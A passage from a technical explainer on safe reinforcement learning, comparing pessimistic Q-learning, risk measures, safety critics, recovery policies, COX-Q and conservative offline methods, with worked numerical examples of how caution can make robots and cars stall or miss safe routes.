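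The greedy action is therefore guaranteed to be safe if the collision penalty satisfies the bound and some action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min / (1 − γ), which is what the agent would earn by receiving the lowest ordinary reward forever. But where the model has little data, its set of possible next states must be large, so the values there may be too low for any action to reach that threshold.

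If a fall remains possible under the model in even one cell of the corridor, every earlier cell would get the value of falling. More experience could remove that uncertainty, which is an advantage over a fixed β, but an agent that stays outside the corridor never gets that experience.

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues trained several models and averaged the targets over them instead of taking the minimum. They found that averaging worked better, and suspected that the minimum was "overly conservative and harmed exploration". The good results with robots that had to avoid falling over are therefore evidence for their penalty and their use of a model, but not for the Bellmin operator.

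Their algorithm did keep a milder form of pessimism. Two networks estimated each Q-value, and the target used the lower estimate. This is common in *actor-critic* methods such as SAC and TD3, where the networks that estimate values are called critics. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, explain that the lower of two estimates equals their average minus half the difference between them. These deductions accumulate over later steps, so a deduction of one point per step adds up to 99 points when γ = 0.99.

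The deduction disappears if the critics come to agree, so familiar routes should regain their value. Until then, the agent may avoid a harmless route only because the critics disagree about it. Nauman and Cygan interpret this as a form of risk aversion towards errors in the estimates. Their method trains a second, optimistic policy for exploration and keeps the pessimistic one for learning. Across 30 simulated locomotion and object-handling tasks, it learned faster and reached better final performance than the methods they compared it with, but the tasks did not measure collisions.

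### Risk at each step and risk over the whole trip

A designer who wants to control risk from chance rather than from mistakes can apply a risk measure such as CVaR at every step or once to the total return. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) explains that controlling the risk of the total return may still let the agent enter very risky states, while controlling risk at every step may make it more cautious, which can be desirable or overly conservative depending on the application.

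The step-by-step version replaces the average over next states with a risk measure ρ:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · ρ( max Q(s′, a′) )

Applying CVaR at each step can be overly conservative because it ignores the way good and bad luck cancel out. Suppose a robot makes 100 moves, each with an even chance of a two-second delay, so the average total delay is 100 seconds. CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes, applied step by step, counts a delay on every move, for a total of 200 seconds. Applied to the whole trip, it gives about 118 seconds. If arriving is worth 150 points and each second of delay subtracts one point, only an agent that applies CVaR to the whole trip sets out.

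When collisions are rare, the order can reverse. In a corridor of 12 moves, each with a 1% chance of a fall, about 11.4% of crossings end in a fall. Suppose both versions use CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes. Falls make up 57% of the worst 20% of crossings, so with the same rewards of 100 and −100, an agent that applies CVaR to the whole return values the crossing at −14 and stays out. The step-by-step version treats each 1% risk as 5%, values the crossing at 8, and enters. A designer therefore can't assume that risk control at every step is more cautious, or that a setting chosen for one version will suit the other.

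The main advantage of the step-by-step version is that it fits Q-learning, since each value depends only on the values one step later. Whole-return measures do not generally have this property, and they can lead to inconsistent plans. A policy that looks best at the start may no longer look best halfway through, when the agent applies the measure to the rest of the trip.

Extreme caution also takes more data. Mortensen and Talebi assume that the learner can sample any action in any state from a simulator. For CVaR applied at each step to the worst share τ of outcomes, their lower bound on the number of samples grows as 1/τ², so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies the bound by 100. For some risk measures, no algorithm can guarantee a good answer from any finite number of samples. The strict worst case is one of these, because an outcome too rare to appear in the samples can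 still determine the value.

One measure avoids the choice between the two versions if there is no discounting. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, developed a form of Q-learning for the *entropic risk measure*. For a random return X, it is

ERM(X) = −(1/b) · ln E[ exp(−bX) ]

E stands for the average, and b sets the degree of risk aversion. A b close to 0 gives the ordinary average, and a very large b gives the worst case. Applying this measure step by step gives the same result as applying it once to the total. The update is

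Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ 1 − exp(−b · z) ], with z = r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where η is the step size and z is the surprise. In the first worked example, the uneventful move was a surprise of +13 and the collision one of −140, so plain Q-learning made a correction about 11 times larger for the collision. With b = 0.01, the correction is 25 times larger. If the two targets stay at 53 and −100, the move settles at a value of 22.1.

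Under this measure, the agent still enters the original corridor. If moves are fully reliable, the return is always 100, and the measure leaves it at 100 whatever the distance. In the 12-move corridor with a 1% risk at each move, the average return is 77. With b = 0.01, the agent values the crossing at 45 and enters.

Too much risk aversion can still give every option a value of minus infinity. Suppose a robot loses a point at each step and fails to get free of an obstacle on 90% of its attempts. It needs ten attempts on average, but the measure gives a value of minus infinity once b reaches about 0.105, because very long delays then dominate the calculation. Su and colleagues' algorithm marks the value as minus infinity when a surprise falls outside a set range. They also cover a related measure, entropic value at risk, which combines results for many values of b and always stays finite.

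The theory assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode, so it does not cover an agent that waits forever. The theory behind the Minmax penalty has the same limitation.

### Separate values for survival and progress

The methods so far combine safety and progress in a single value. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) describes a method that learns them separately. A regular controller is trained to reach the goal efficiently, and an emergency controller is trained to keep the agent within a set of safe states.

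The emergency controller maximizes the long-run survival rate Λ, where the probability of remaining safe for n steps is roughly proportional to Λⁿ. At Λ = 1 the agent can stay safe indefinitely, while at Λ = 0.9 its chance of remaining safe falls by a tenth with each step. The risk compounds as it did in the corridor, but here the rate comes from actual transitions instead of an assumed rate of mistakes.

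Its Q-values cover pairs of actions, with u for the regular controller and v for the emergency controller. The update target is

max min Q(s′, u′, v′) / Q₀ if s′ is safe, and 0 otherwise

The maximum is over emergency actions and the minimum is over regular ones, so the emergency controller learns to handle the regular controller's most dangerous choice. Q₀, the value of one fixed reference entry, keeps the Q-values from shrinking or growing without limit. The regular controller learns more slowly, so it can treat the safety values as nearly settled. Its update gives more weight to next states with better prospects of long-term survival.

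The first test used a five-by-five grid with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal. The shortest safe route took eight moves. At each step, the regular controller chose a direction and the emergency controller chose one of two modes. In Normal mode, the agent moved as intended 70% of the time and could slip into a hazard. In Shield mode, it moved as intended only 60% of the time, but it stayed in place whenever a move would have taken it into a hazard. The second test used a simulated driving task simplified to 169 safe states, with similar modes and a row of hazards across the middle.

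Lin and colleagues trained each method with 100 random seeds and tested the policies without exploration. A trial ended at the goal, at a violation or after 60 decisions. In both tests, their method had a violation probability of exactly zero, so it missed the goal only when a trial reached the 60-decision limit. They describe its goal probability as "substantial". Two earlier safe-learning methods, RCRL and RESPO, reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

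The count of zero violations depends heavily on Shield mode, which prevents them by design. The method still had to learn to use this mode, and the two older methods entered hazards even though they had the same modes available. But the tests do not show how well the method would work for a robot without such a safe option. The count also covers only the tested policies. During training, the agent took random actions, including random choices of mode, and the study did not count the resulting violations.

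The separation may also slow the agent down. Away from the hazards, both modes are equally safe, so the emergency controller does not favor the faster one. It can leave Shield on where the agent does not need it, so more moves go astray and the trip takes longer.

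## Learning a separate estimate of collision risk

An agent can keep its ordinary Q-values for progress and learn a second value, the probability of a later collision. Researchers often call this second value a safety critic. It lets a designer set the acceptable risk directly, say at 5%, instead of guessing which penalty would produce it. But the agent then depends on the accuracy of this estimate. If the estimate is too high, the agent may avoid routes that are safe enough.

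### Risk as a second Q-value

Geibel and Wysotzki learn risk with an update much like that of Q-learning. The agent receives a signal of 1 if it enters an error state and 0 otherwise. Since an error state ends the episode and there is no discounting, the expected total of this signal is exactly the probability of ever entering one. The update target is 1 after a collision and 0 at the goal. After any other step it is

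Q_risk(s′, a*)

where a* is the action the agent currently prefers in the next state. Suppose a move ends in a collision one time in ten and otherwise leads to a state where the preferred action has a risk of 0.02. Its collision-risk value settles at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118.

The agent prefers the action with the highest score

ξ · Q(s, a) − Q_risk(s, a)

where ξ is the weight on ordinary reward. The algorithm searches for the right weight as follows:

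1. Set ξ to 0, so that only risk counts, and learn the policy with the lowest risk. If this policy breaks the risk threshold, the search has no acceptable starting point.
2. Raise ξ a little and continue learning until the policy is stable again.
3. Repeat until the risk in some state goes above the threshold, and keep the last policy that met it.

If the risk is discounted at the same rate as the reward, the score and a collision penalty of 1/ξ lead to the same best policies. The search therefore starts with an infinitely large penalty and reduces it.

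Geibel and Wysotzki tested the method on a six-by-six grid where the 11 cells in the left column and bottom row were error states. One goal was next to these cells and the other was in the opposite corner. Reaching either goal gave a reward of 1, the discount factor γ was 0.9, and 21% of moves went in a wrong direction. The risk threshold was 0.13.

The lowest-risk policy had a mean value of 0.442, compared with 0.46 for the policy that ignored risk. Caution therefore lowered the mean value by about 4%, mainly because the agent sometimes headed for the more distant goal. The paper counts 11 unsafe states for the lowest-risk policy and 13 for the other, but both counts include the 11 error states, so ignoring risk pushed only two ordinary cells over the threshold. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, equivalent to a penalty of about 1.6. The resulting policy was between the other two and had no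 ordinary cell over the threshold.

Caution did little to keep the agent from reaching a goal here, partly because the agent could not wait safely. Its moves went astray so often that if it stayed away from both goals, it would eventually slip into an error state, so even the lowest-risk policy headed for a goal. The result may not apply to tasks where a robot can stay safe by stopping.

### A route the search can miss

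When waiting is safe, the search can end in over-caution even if every estimate is correct. Suppose an agent has three choices and the threshold is 6%:

| Choice | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 0% |
| Detour | 30 | 5% |
| Short route | 80 | 12% |

The detour is the best single choice within the threshold, but the agent never takes it. The short route scores better than waiting once ξ passes 0.12 / 80 = 0.0015. The detour scores better than waiting only once ξ passes 0.05 / 30 = 0.0017, and by then the short route scores well above the detour. So the agent switches straight from waiting to the short route, which exceeds the threshold, and the search returns the waiting policy.

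This can happen whenever a moderately risky route gives less value for its risk than a more dangerous one. Geibel and Wysotzki present their algorithm as a heuristic, and it considers only policies that always make the same choice in the same state.

### Lagrange multipliers

Most later methods adjust the weight continuously. They maximize

Q(s, a) − λ · (Q_risk(s, a) − d)

where d is the risk limit and λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a penalty weight that the agent adjusts during training:

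λ ← max(0, λ + η · (estimated risk − d))

η is a step size. While the estimated risk is above the limit, λ rises and collisions weigh more heavily. Once the risk falls below the limit, λ falls too, and the agent can pay more attention to its goal. λ plays the role of 1/ξ but usually starts small, so the agent tends to be reckless early in training, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's agent starts out cautious.

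In the example above, the agent takes the short route until λ reaches about 667 and then switches to waiting. Its risk drops to zero, λ falls, and it returns to the short route. It spends about half its training on each. A policy that chose between them at random would have a risk of 6% and an average value of 40, more than the detour's 30, but half of its trips would time out. If training stops at an arbitrary moment, the final agent may always take the short route or always wait.

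A worse problem arises if the estimated risk never falls below the limit, because the limit cannot be met or the estimate is too high. Then λ keeps rising until the reward for reaching the goal hardly matters.

### Rejecting actions above a threshold

An agent can also reject any action whose collision-risk value exceeds the threshold. In the three-way example, it would reject the short route and take the detour. This works like the action filters described earlier, except that the agent learns which actions to forbid.

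Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced a method of this kind called Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, or SQRL. It builds on SAC, an actor-critic method, and has two phases:

1. The agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. It learns a policy and a collision-risk value.
2. It moves to the real task. At each step it samples several actions, discards those above the risk threshold and chooses among the rest. A Lagrange multiplier also trains the policy to propose acceptable actions.

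If every sampled action has an estimated risk above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode. High risk estimates can therefore directly cause the agent to stall.

SQRL discounts future failures, so its threshold does not limit the probability of failing during the whole trip. With the default discount factor of 0.7, a certain failure six steps away has a value of 0.7⁶ = 0.12, which exceeds the default threshold of 0.1. At seven steps the value is 0.08, so the agent may proceed. Discounting prevents distant dangers from blocking every action but can also let the agent approach a trap that it can no longer escape.

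The team tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- In a navigation task called drunk spider, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way around. It fell in about 1% of episodes while learning the final task.
- A four-legged robot called Minitaur practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while plain SAC fell about three times as often.
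- A robot hand had to rotate a cube without dropping it. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but plain SAC performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe SQRL's policy here as overly cautious.

In the navigation task, the agent went around the lava when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. It still reached its goal by the longer route, so taking that route was not overcautious if the bridge really was too risky.

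Learning the collision-risk value was harder. If the training data include an early, poorly trained policy, a safe action can look dangerous because unsafe ones followed it. SQRL therefore trains this value mostly on recent data from the filtered policy. Even so, the estimates at the start of training were so pessimistic that they ruled out most safe actions. To correct this, SQRL computes the update target with next actions from the unfiltered policy.

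### A second policy for escaping danger

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the collision-risk value to switch between two policies. The task policy learns only to complete the task, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Before training on the task, the agent learns about danger from recorded examples of collisions and other failures.

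The task policy then has to learn what happens when the recovery policy overrules it. As in the junction example, an agent that records only the executed action may keep proposing the forbidden one. Recovery RL instead records the task policy's proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action. In a test where a robot arm had to extract one block without toppling others, an agent trained without this relabelling rarely completed the task. This is good evidence that recording only the executed action, and not just setting a strict threshold, can stop an agent from reaching its goal.

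Across six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to safety violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was about three times as high, based on three training runs per method.

An agent can score well on this ratio even if most of its episodes time out. Thananjeyan and colleagues add 1 to the counts of successes and violations to avoid dividing by zero. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent with 10 successes, no violations and 990 timeouts would score 11, while one with 900 successes and 100 violations would score only 8.9. Timeouts don't explain Recovery RL's high ratio on the block-extraction task, where the separate counts show that its best version had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

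That version used a learned model of the environment to plan its recovery actions. A version without a model did much worse with the blocks. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the agent had usually detected the danger but failed to escape it. A lower threshold might have given it more time but also caused more interruptions.

Recovery RL was less sensitive to its risk threshold than the penalty-based methods were to their penalty weights. It also performed well in the block task with only 1,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 20,000, but got worse with fewer than 1,000.

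### Deliberately overestimating risk

An agent that chooses actions for their low estimated risk tends to choose those whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose four actions each have a true risk of 0.05 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the four estimates is then about zero on average, so the chosen action often appears almost riskless when its true risk is 0.05.

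Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter this by overestimating the probability of failure on purpose. Their training loss has the usual term that moves each estimate towards its update target, plus

α · (average Q_risk of recorded actions − average Q_risk of actions the current policy would choose)

Minimizing the loss raises the risk estimates of actions the policy is likely to choose and lowers those of recorded actions. An action that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely taken therefore gets a higher risk estimate. The term has the opposite sign to the one in conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions.

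The agent accepts an action if its estimated risk is at most

(1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the largest acceptable probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0005. Since Q_risk covers all future failures and not just the next step, an action with a 1% chance of eventual failure would not pass, even though the designer accepts 5%. If the recent failure rate is above χ, the threshold is negative and no action with a valid probability can pass.

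Bharadhwaj and colleagues recognize that a large overestimate of risk could stop the agent from acting. Their program therefore draws at most 100 candidate actions from the policy, and if none passes the risk test, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The agent keeps moving, though it may not get closer to the goal.

The method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. The five simulated tasks included navigating a maze with traps, pushing a block and walking on four legs. Task rewards were similar to or better than those of the other methods, including one that did not account for safety. With a stricter χ, there were fewer failures but reward grew more slowly. Even χ = 0 did not prevent failures early in training, when the estimates were still poor.

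Overestimation therefore did not necessarily reduce performance. In the tests, values of α from 0.05 to 5 gave nearly the same results. The study reports average reward rather than arrivals and timeouts, which makes it harder to tell whether some episodes stalled.

### How an overestimate closes a safe route

Suppose the true risk of going through a doorway is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.07. The agent should go through. But it has two networks that estimate the risk, each with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and to be safe it uses the larger estimate. On average, that is

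0.05 + 0.05 / √π ≈ 0.078

which is already above the threshold. The chance that both estimates are below 0.07 is 0.655² = 0.43, so the agent rejects the doorway 57% of the time. Adding more networks makes it more cautious:

| Estimates, of which the agent uses the largest | Average result | Chance of rejecting the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.078 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.108 | 88% |

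A trained network normally gives the same estimate each time it receives the same input, so if it overestimates the risk at a doorway, the agent won't go through until further training changes the estimate. If the errors varied from one moment to the next, the agent could wait at the doorway and would soon get an estimate low enough to proceed.

Long routes are more vulnerable because every step must pass. If a corridor has three such steps, each with a true collision-risk value of 0.05 and independent errors, all three pass only 0.43³ = 8% of the time. If the agent also uses the larger estimate in its update targets, the overestimate spreads back to earlier steps and grows.

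Raising the threshold to 0.13 would reduce the chance of rejecting the doorway to about 11%. But an action with a true risk of 0.10, above the level the designer wanted to allow, would then pass about 53% of the time. Better estimates avoid this trade-off. If the standard deviation fell to 0.01, the original threshold would wrongly reject the doorway less than 5% of the time.

### Slowing down when the estimate is uncertain

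Another option is to slow the robot down when its estimate of collision risk is uncertain, as Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) did in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. Their method predicts the probability of a collision over the next few steps from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements. It is a planning method, not a form of Q-learning, but it addresses the same problem of uncertain risk estimates.

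Several networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, produce a score f. The robot uses the estimate

risk = L( average of f + λ_STD · standard deviation of f )

where L converts the score into a probability and λ_STD sets how much disagreement counts. If the average score is −3, the estimated risk is about 5% without the uncertainty term. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and λ_STD = 2, it rises to 50%. The planner multiplies this estimate by a collision cost that grows with the square of the speed, so an uncertain robot moves slowly and any crash should do less damage.

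Kahn and colleagues first trained a simulated quadrotor to fly past an obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. Without the uncertainty term, it came close to the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. Adding the term made the crashes slower, but final performance fell when λ_STD was too high.

Replacing the uncertainty with a constant was much less effective. Small constants reduced task performance without making training safer, and a large constant improved safety but greatly reduced performance. So the benefit came from being cautious in the right places, not just from flying more slowly everywhere.

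A real quadrotor with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second showed the same trade-off. With λ_STD = 2 it crashed less, especially at high speed, but its final performance remained below the optimum. The team suggests that the uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic, leaving the robot "perpetually scared", or that the robot may have settled on a poor strategy because nothing encouraged it to look for a better one.

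The result was better for a small radio-controlled car with λ_STD = 1. Compared with the car without the uncertainty term, it had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 metres per second, reached similar speeds, and got to the end of the track about as often. The comparison used only two training runs for each setting.

Slowing down has an advantage over rejecting the doorway because the robot still moves through unfamiliar places and can learn that they are safe. The quadrotor's results show that slowing down may not be enough if the weight on uncertainty is too high or the robot explores too little.

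### COX-Q

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, March 2026) presents Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning, or COX-Q. This actor-critic method aims to limit risk during exploration without making the agent overly cautious. It learns separate values for reward and cost. The cost can be any safety penalty, so its limit d applies to the expected total cost, which is not necessarily a probability.

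COX-Q extends optimistic exploration, in which the agent shifts its actions towards those that might earn more reward than it currently expects. McCarthy and colleagues used this idea in ORAC, which they developed to overcome the timid exploration in their two-route maze. ORAC does not limit the cost the agent incurs while collecting data.

COX-Q first chooses the direction of the shift. The agent moves towards higher reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and otherwise combines raising reward with lowering cost, weighting cost by λ. COX-Q then corrects the direction if the shift would raise the estimated cost or lower the estimated reward.

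Suppose a car can change its speed and steer away from another vehicle. One unit of speed adds 2 to the estimated reward and 1 to the estimated cost. One unit of steering subtracts 1 from the cost and leaves the reward unchanged. If the policy varies both controls equally, the correction works like this:

| λ | Combined shift | Problem | Corrected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Speed +1.5, steering +0.5 | Cost rises | Speed +1, steering +1 |
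| 4 | Speed −2, steering +4 | Reward falls | Speed 0, steering +4 |

With a large λ, the uncorrected shift makes the car slow down. The correction keeps the steering and removes the braking, so the car explores a safer action without giving up progress.

The second step limits how far the agent shifts. If the estimated collision risk is 0.03, the limit is 0.05 and each unit of shift adds 0.01, the agent can shift by at most two units. If the estimate is already over the limit and the shift would raise it further, the agent does not shift at all. This step works only if the risk estimates are accurate, which they often aren't early in training.

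COX-Q also estimates costs more carefully. Several networks each predict a range of possible total costs. COX-Q pools these predictions and can drop some of the lowest to avoid underestimating the cost. If the pooled predictions are 0, 0, 1 and 3, their average is 1, and dropping one of the zeros raises it to 1.33. Dropping more of the lowest predictions makes the estimate more cautious.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in a driving simulator where the other vehicles reacted to the car. The car had to overtake on a two-lane highway, or turn left at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights and then change lanes. It earned reward for distance travelled and a bonus of 30 for reaching the goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side had a cost of 10. Episodes timed out after 60 seconds.

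The team trained each method once and tested it in 2,000 episodes per scenario. Each cell gives the number of collisions, followed by the number of timeouts:

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 331 / 0 | 183 / 0 | 195 / 0 |
| SACLag | 194 / 2 | 33 / 0 | 55 / 0 |
| CAL | 186 / 1 | 23 / 1 | 36 / 17 |
| ORAC | 97 / 887 | 18 / 12 | 28 / 86 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 21 / 5 |

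CPPOPID is a form of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and SACLag adds a multiplier to SAC. CAL also uses deliberately high cost estimates.

The overtaking results closely resemble the invented example of agents A and B at the start. ORAC and COX-Q both collided in about 5% of episodes, but ORAC timed out in 44% and COX-Q never did. If every episode without a recorded failure or timeout ended at the goal, ORAC reached it in 51% of episodes and COX-Q in 95%. ORAC was therefore over-cautious by at least 44 percentage points at that collision rate.

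Even among the episodes that did not time out, ORAC collided more often than COX-Q, at 8.7% compared with 5.0%.

ORAC was cautious in testing even though it had 3,215 collisions and departures from the road while learning to overtake, compared with 1,665 for COX-Q. Its many crashes may have led it to predict danger even where a more careful driver would be safe. Li and colleagues attribute COX-Q's advantage to the way it resolves conflicts between reward and cost. CAL had fewer collisions and departures from the road during training than COX-Q in all three scenarios.

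The team trained each method only once, so another run of ORAC might have stalled more or less often. In the robot-arm study, some runs failed while others with identical settings succeeded. ORAC's code was also unavailable, and the team could not find settings that made its own version of the original method stable on this task, so it tested ORAC's exploration rule with COX-Q's type of value estimates. This makes the comparison of exploration rules fairer, but the original ORAC might have performed differently.

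The cost limit was also unusually strict, at 0.01 per episode. With a cost of 10 per incident, that allows about one incident in 1,000 episodes. Even COX-Q had about seven per 1,000 at the intersection and more than 50 when overtaking. The limit was meant to keep the agents above it, where the corrections matter most. It also pushed λ upward throughout training, which may have made ORAC's stalling worse. The driving tests did not use the option of dropping low predictions of cost, so they do not show how that form of caution affects arrivals.

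Li and colleagues also found that when a collision had a higher cost than leaving the road, the car learned to drive off the road to avoid collisions. Costs based on closeness or time to collision sped up early learning but led to worse final performance than a simple cost for each incident. Penalties before contact did help in the robot-arm and intersection studies, so a designer should test them on the task at hand.

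In a separate set of navigation tasks, with ten training runs per method, COX-Q earned similar or higher rewards than the other methods that reuse past experience. Its exploration rule made little difference. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early training steps, and the main problem was that the agent underestimated costs it had rarely encountered. COX-Q's cost estimates became accurate as training continued, while those of the other methods remained too high or unstable. CAL can become too conservative when costs are rare and it makes many updates per step, so the experiments limited it to one.

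## Conservative Q-learning from recorded data

Most of the agents described so far learned by driving, and many crashed often while learning. Offline reinforcement learning avoids crashes during training by using only recorded data, such as logs of human drivers. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method, discourages an agent from taking actions that are rare in the recordings, whether or not they are dangerous.

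### Why unrecorded actions look too good

The neural network estimates a value for every action, including actions missing from the recorded data. It extrapolates those values from similar situations, and some are too high. The maximum in the update target tends to select these overestimated actions, and an offline agent cannot try them to correct the estimates. Each error then spreads to the recorded actions that lead to the state where it occurs.

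The error can also grow with each round of updates. Suppose the network always values some unrecorded action 5% above the best recorded one. With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the values by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 100 rounds they are 48 times too large, and after 600 rounds more than ten billion times. In *Offline reinforcement learning*, Kumar and Singh (2021) show a similar failure in real training, where an ordinary method's Q-values reached about ten billion in some cases while its policy earned a negative return.

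### The loss

Deep Q-learning adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, which is normally the average squared gap between the Q-values and their update targets. Kumar and colleagues add two terms:

loss = α · (average Q of actions the policy would choose − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

All the averages are over recorded states. The first term lowers the value of the actions the agent would currently choose. The second raises the value of the actions the recorded drivers took, so the two terms cancel where the agent would act as the drivers did. The last term is the usual Q-learning loss, which keeps the value of each recorded action near its target. Here α is the weight on caution, not the learning rate.

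For a table, we can work out the effect exactly. Suppose the policy always takes one action in a state, and this action makes up a share p of the recordings there. The part of the loss that depends on its Q-value is

αQ − αpQ + ½ · p · (Q − target)²

This is smallest where α(1 − p) + p(Q − target) = 0, which gives

Q = target − α(1/p − 1)

| Share of the recordings | Deduction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
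| 50% | α |
| 20% | 4α |
| 5% | 19α |
| 1% | 99α |

The values of recorded actions that the policy never takes rise by α. The loss has no squared term for an action that was never recorded, so in a table that action's value would fall without limit.

The deductions add up along a route. If an agent follows ten moves that each have a 5% share, the value at the start falls by about 124α with γ = 0.9. With α = 1, the drop exceeds a goal reward of 100.

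The second term keeps the estimates from falling too far. On three sets of recordings from a simulated hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL underestimated the true return by 7 to 43 points, compared with 23 to 157 points without that term. Taking the lower of two networks' estimates, a milder form of pessimism common in actor-critic methods, produced estimates millions of points too high.

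Kumar and colleagues mainly used a version in which the first average becomes ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions. This mostly lowers the values of the actions that currently have the highest values, and barely changes an unrecorded action whose value is already low.

### A safe gap and a risky habit

None of these terms refers to collisions. Suppose a robot has to get past a parked trolley. In the recordings, 95% of drivers squeezed past on the near side and 5% used a wide gap on the far side. Getting through is worth 80 and a collision −100. The gap never leads to a collision, so it is worth 80. The squeeze ends in a collision one time in ten, so it is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62. The recordings are extensive enough to show both values, so plain Q-learning would choose the gap.

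With the ln Σ exp version of the loss, the values settle as follows:

| α | Gap | Squeeze | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 62 | Gap |
| 1 | 64.4 | 62.8 | Gap |
| 5 | 61.8 | 63.0 | Squeeze |

The agent's choice changes at α = 1.9. Above that value, it copies the drivers' habit and collides in a tenth of its attempts, even though the data include a safe alternative. The recorded collisions lower the squeeze's value, as they would under plain Q-learning, but CQL adds no further penalty for them.

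Now suppose that the 95% turned back at the trolley instead, and that turning back is worth 0. If α is above 8.4, the agent will also turn back and never reach the goal, even though its data include a safe route.

More recordings do not help by themselves, because the deduction depends on the share of drivers who used the gap, not their number. If 50,000 out of a million drivers passed through safely, the share is still 5%. More data does, however, allow a smaller α. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, α must outweigh the random error in the estimates, so four times as many recordings of each state halve the α needed.

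CQL reduces collisions if the recorded drivers were careful. If 95% of them had used the gap, the same deduction would have steered the agent away from the squeeze. Safe-Support Q-Learning explicitly requires a data-collecting policy that stays within safe states, but CQL accepts any recordings. Its guarantee of "safe policy improvement" means only that, with high probability, the agent's return will not fall far below that of the recorded drivers.

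CQL corrects the Q-values of unfamiliar actions only in states that appear in the recordings. If a robot drifts into a position that no driver was ever in, training has not corrected its Q-values there, even if the recordings were careful.

### Why a cost limit is hard to add

The safety critics learn a second value for collisions or other costs and impose a limit on it. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why simple combinations of this approach with learning from recorded data fail.

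One combination applies CQL to the costs with the signs reversed, which raises the estimated costs of the agent's chosen actions and lowers those of recorded actions. This is a problem when the agent's chosen action is itself a recorded one. In the trolley example, suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05. If the agent always takes the gap, the cost estimate for the gap rises by 19α. Even with α = 0.01, the estimate for this harmless action is 0.19, well over the limit, while the estimate for the squeeze, which the agent never takes, drops from 0.10 to 0.09. Conservative Safety Critics use the same reversed term, but their agents keep driving and can collect data that would correct the estimates. Xu and colleagues did not include this combination in their comparison, so the case against it rests on this argument alone.

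Another combination both keeps the agent's behaviour close to the recordings and limits its collisions. If half the recordings come from a reckless driver, these requirements conflict, because an agent that matches the data will be reckless half the time. Deleting the reckless half removes the conflict but also removes the most rewarding manoeuvres, some of which may be safe in the right place.

Xu and colleagues tested this second kind on three simulated running robots. The cost was the force applied at the joints, which wears out motors, and its discounted total was limited to 30. Half of each set of two million recorded steps came from a policy that met the limit, and half from one that earned more reward but exceeded it. One of the combined methods, BEAR-Lagrangian, had one multiplier for the cost limit and another for staying close to the data. The two rose in turn to enforce their separate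 requirements, until the reward had little influence on the policy. The same can happen with a single multiplier when its limit cannot be met.

### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues' own method, CPQ, treats unrecorded actions as if they were unsafe. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network trained on the recordings scores how unusual each proposed action is in its state. CPQ raises the cost value of the unusual ones above the limit and leaves the rest to the ordinary update.
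2. The reward update counts the next action only if its cost value is within the limit. With l for the limit, the target is r + γ · Q(s′, a′) if Q_cost(s′, a′) ≤ l, and r otherwise.
3. The policy maximizes reward values under the same rule, so an action over the limit counts as 0.

In the trolley example, the squeeze has a cost of 0.10, so CPQ counts its value as 0. The gap has a cost of 0 and keeps its full value of 80, however few drivers used it. CPQ therefore solves CQL's problem, provided the network classifies the gap as an action in the recorded data. If it doesn't, the gap's value also counts as 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer it to anything else.

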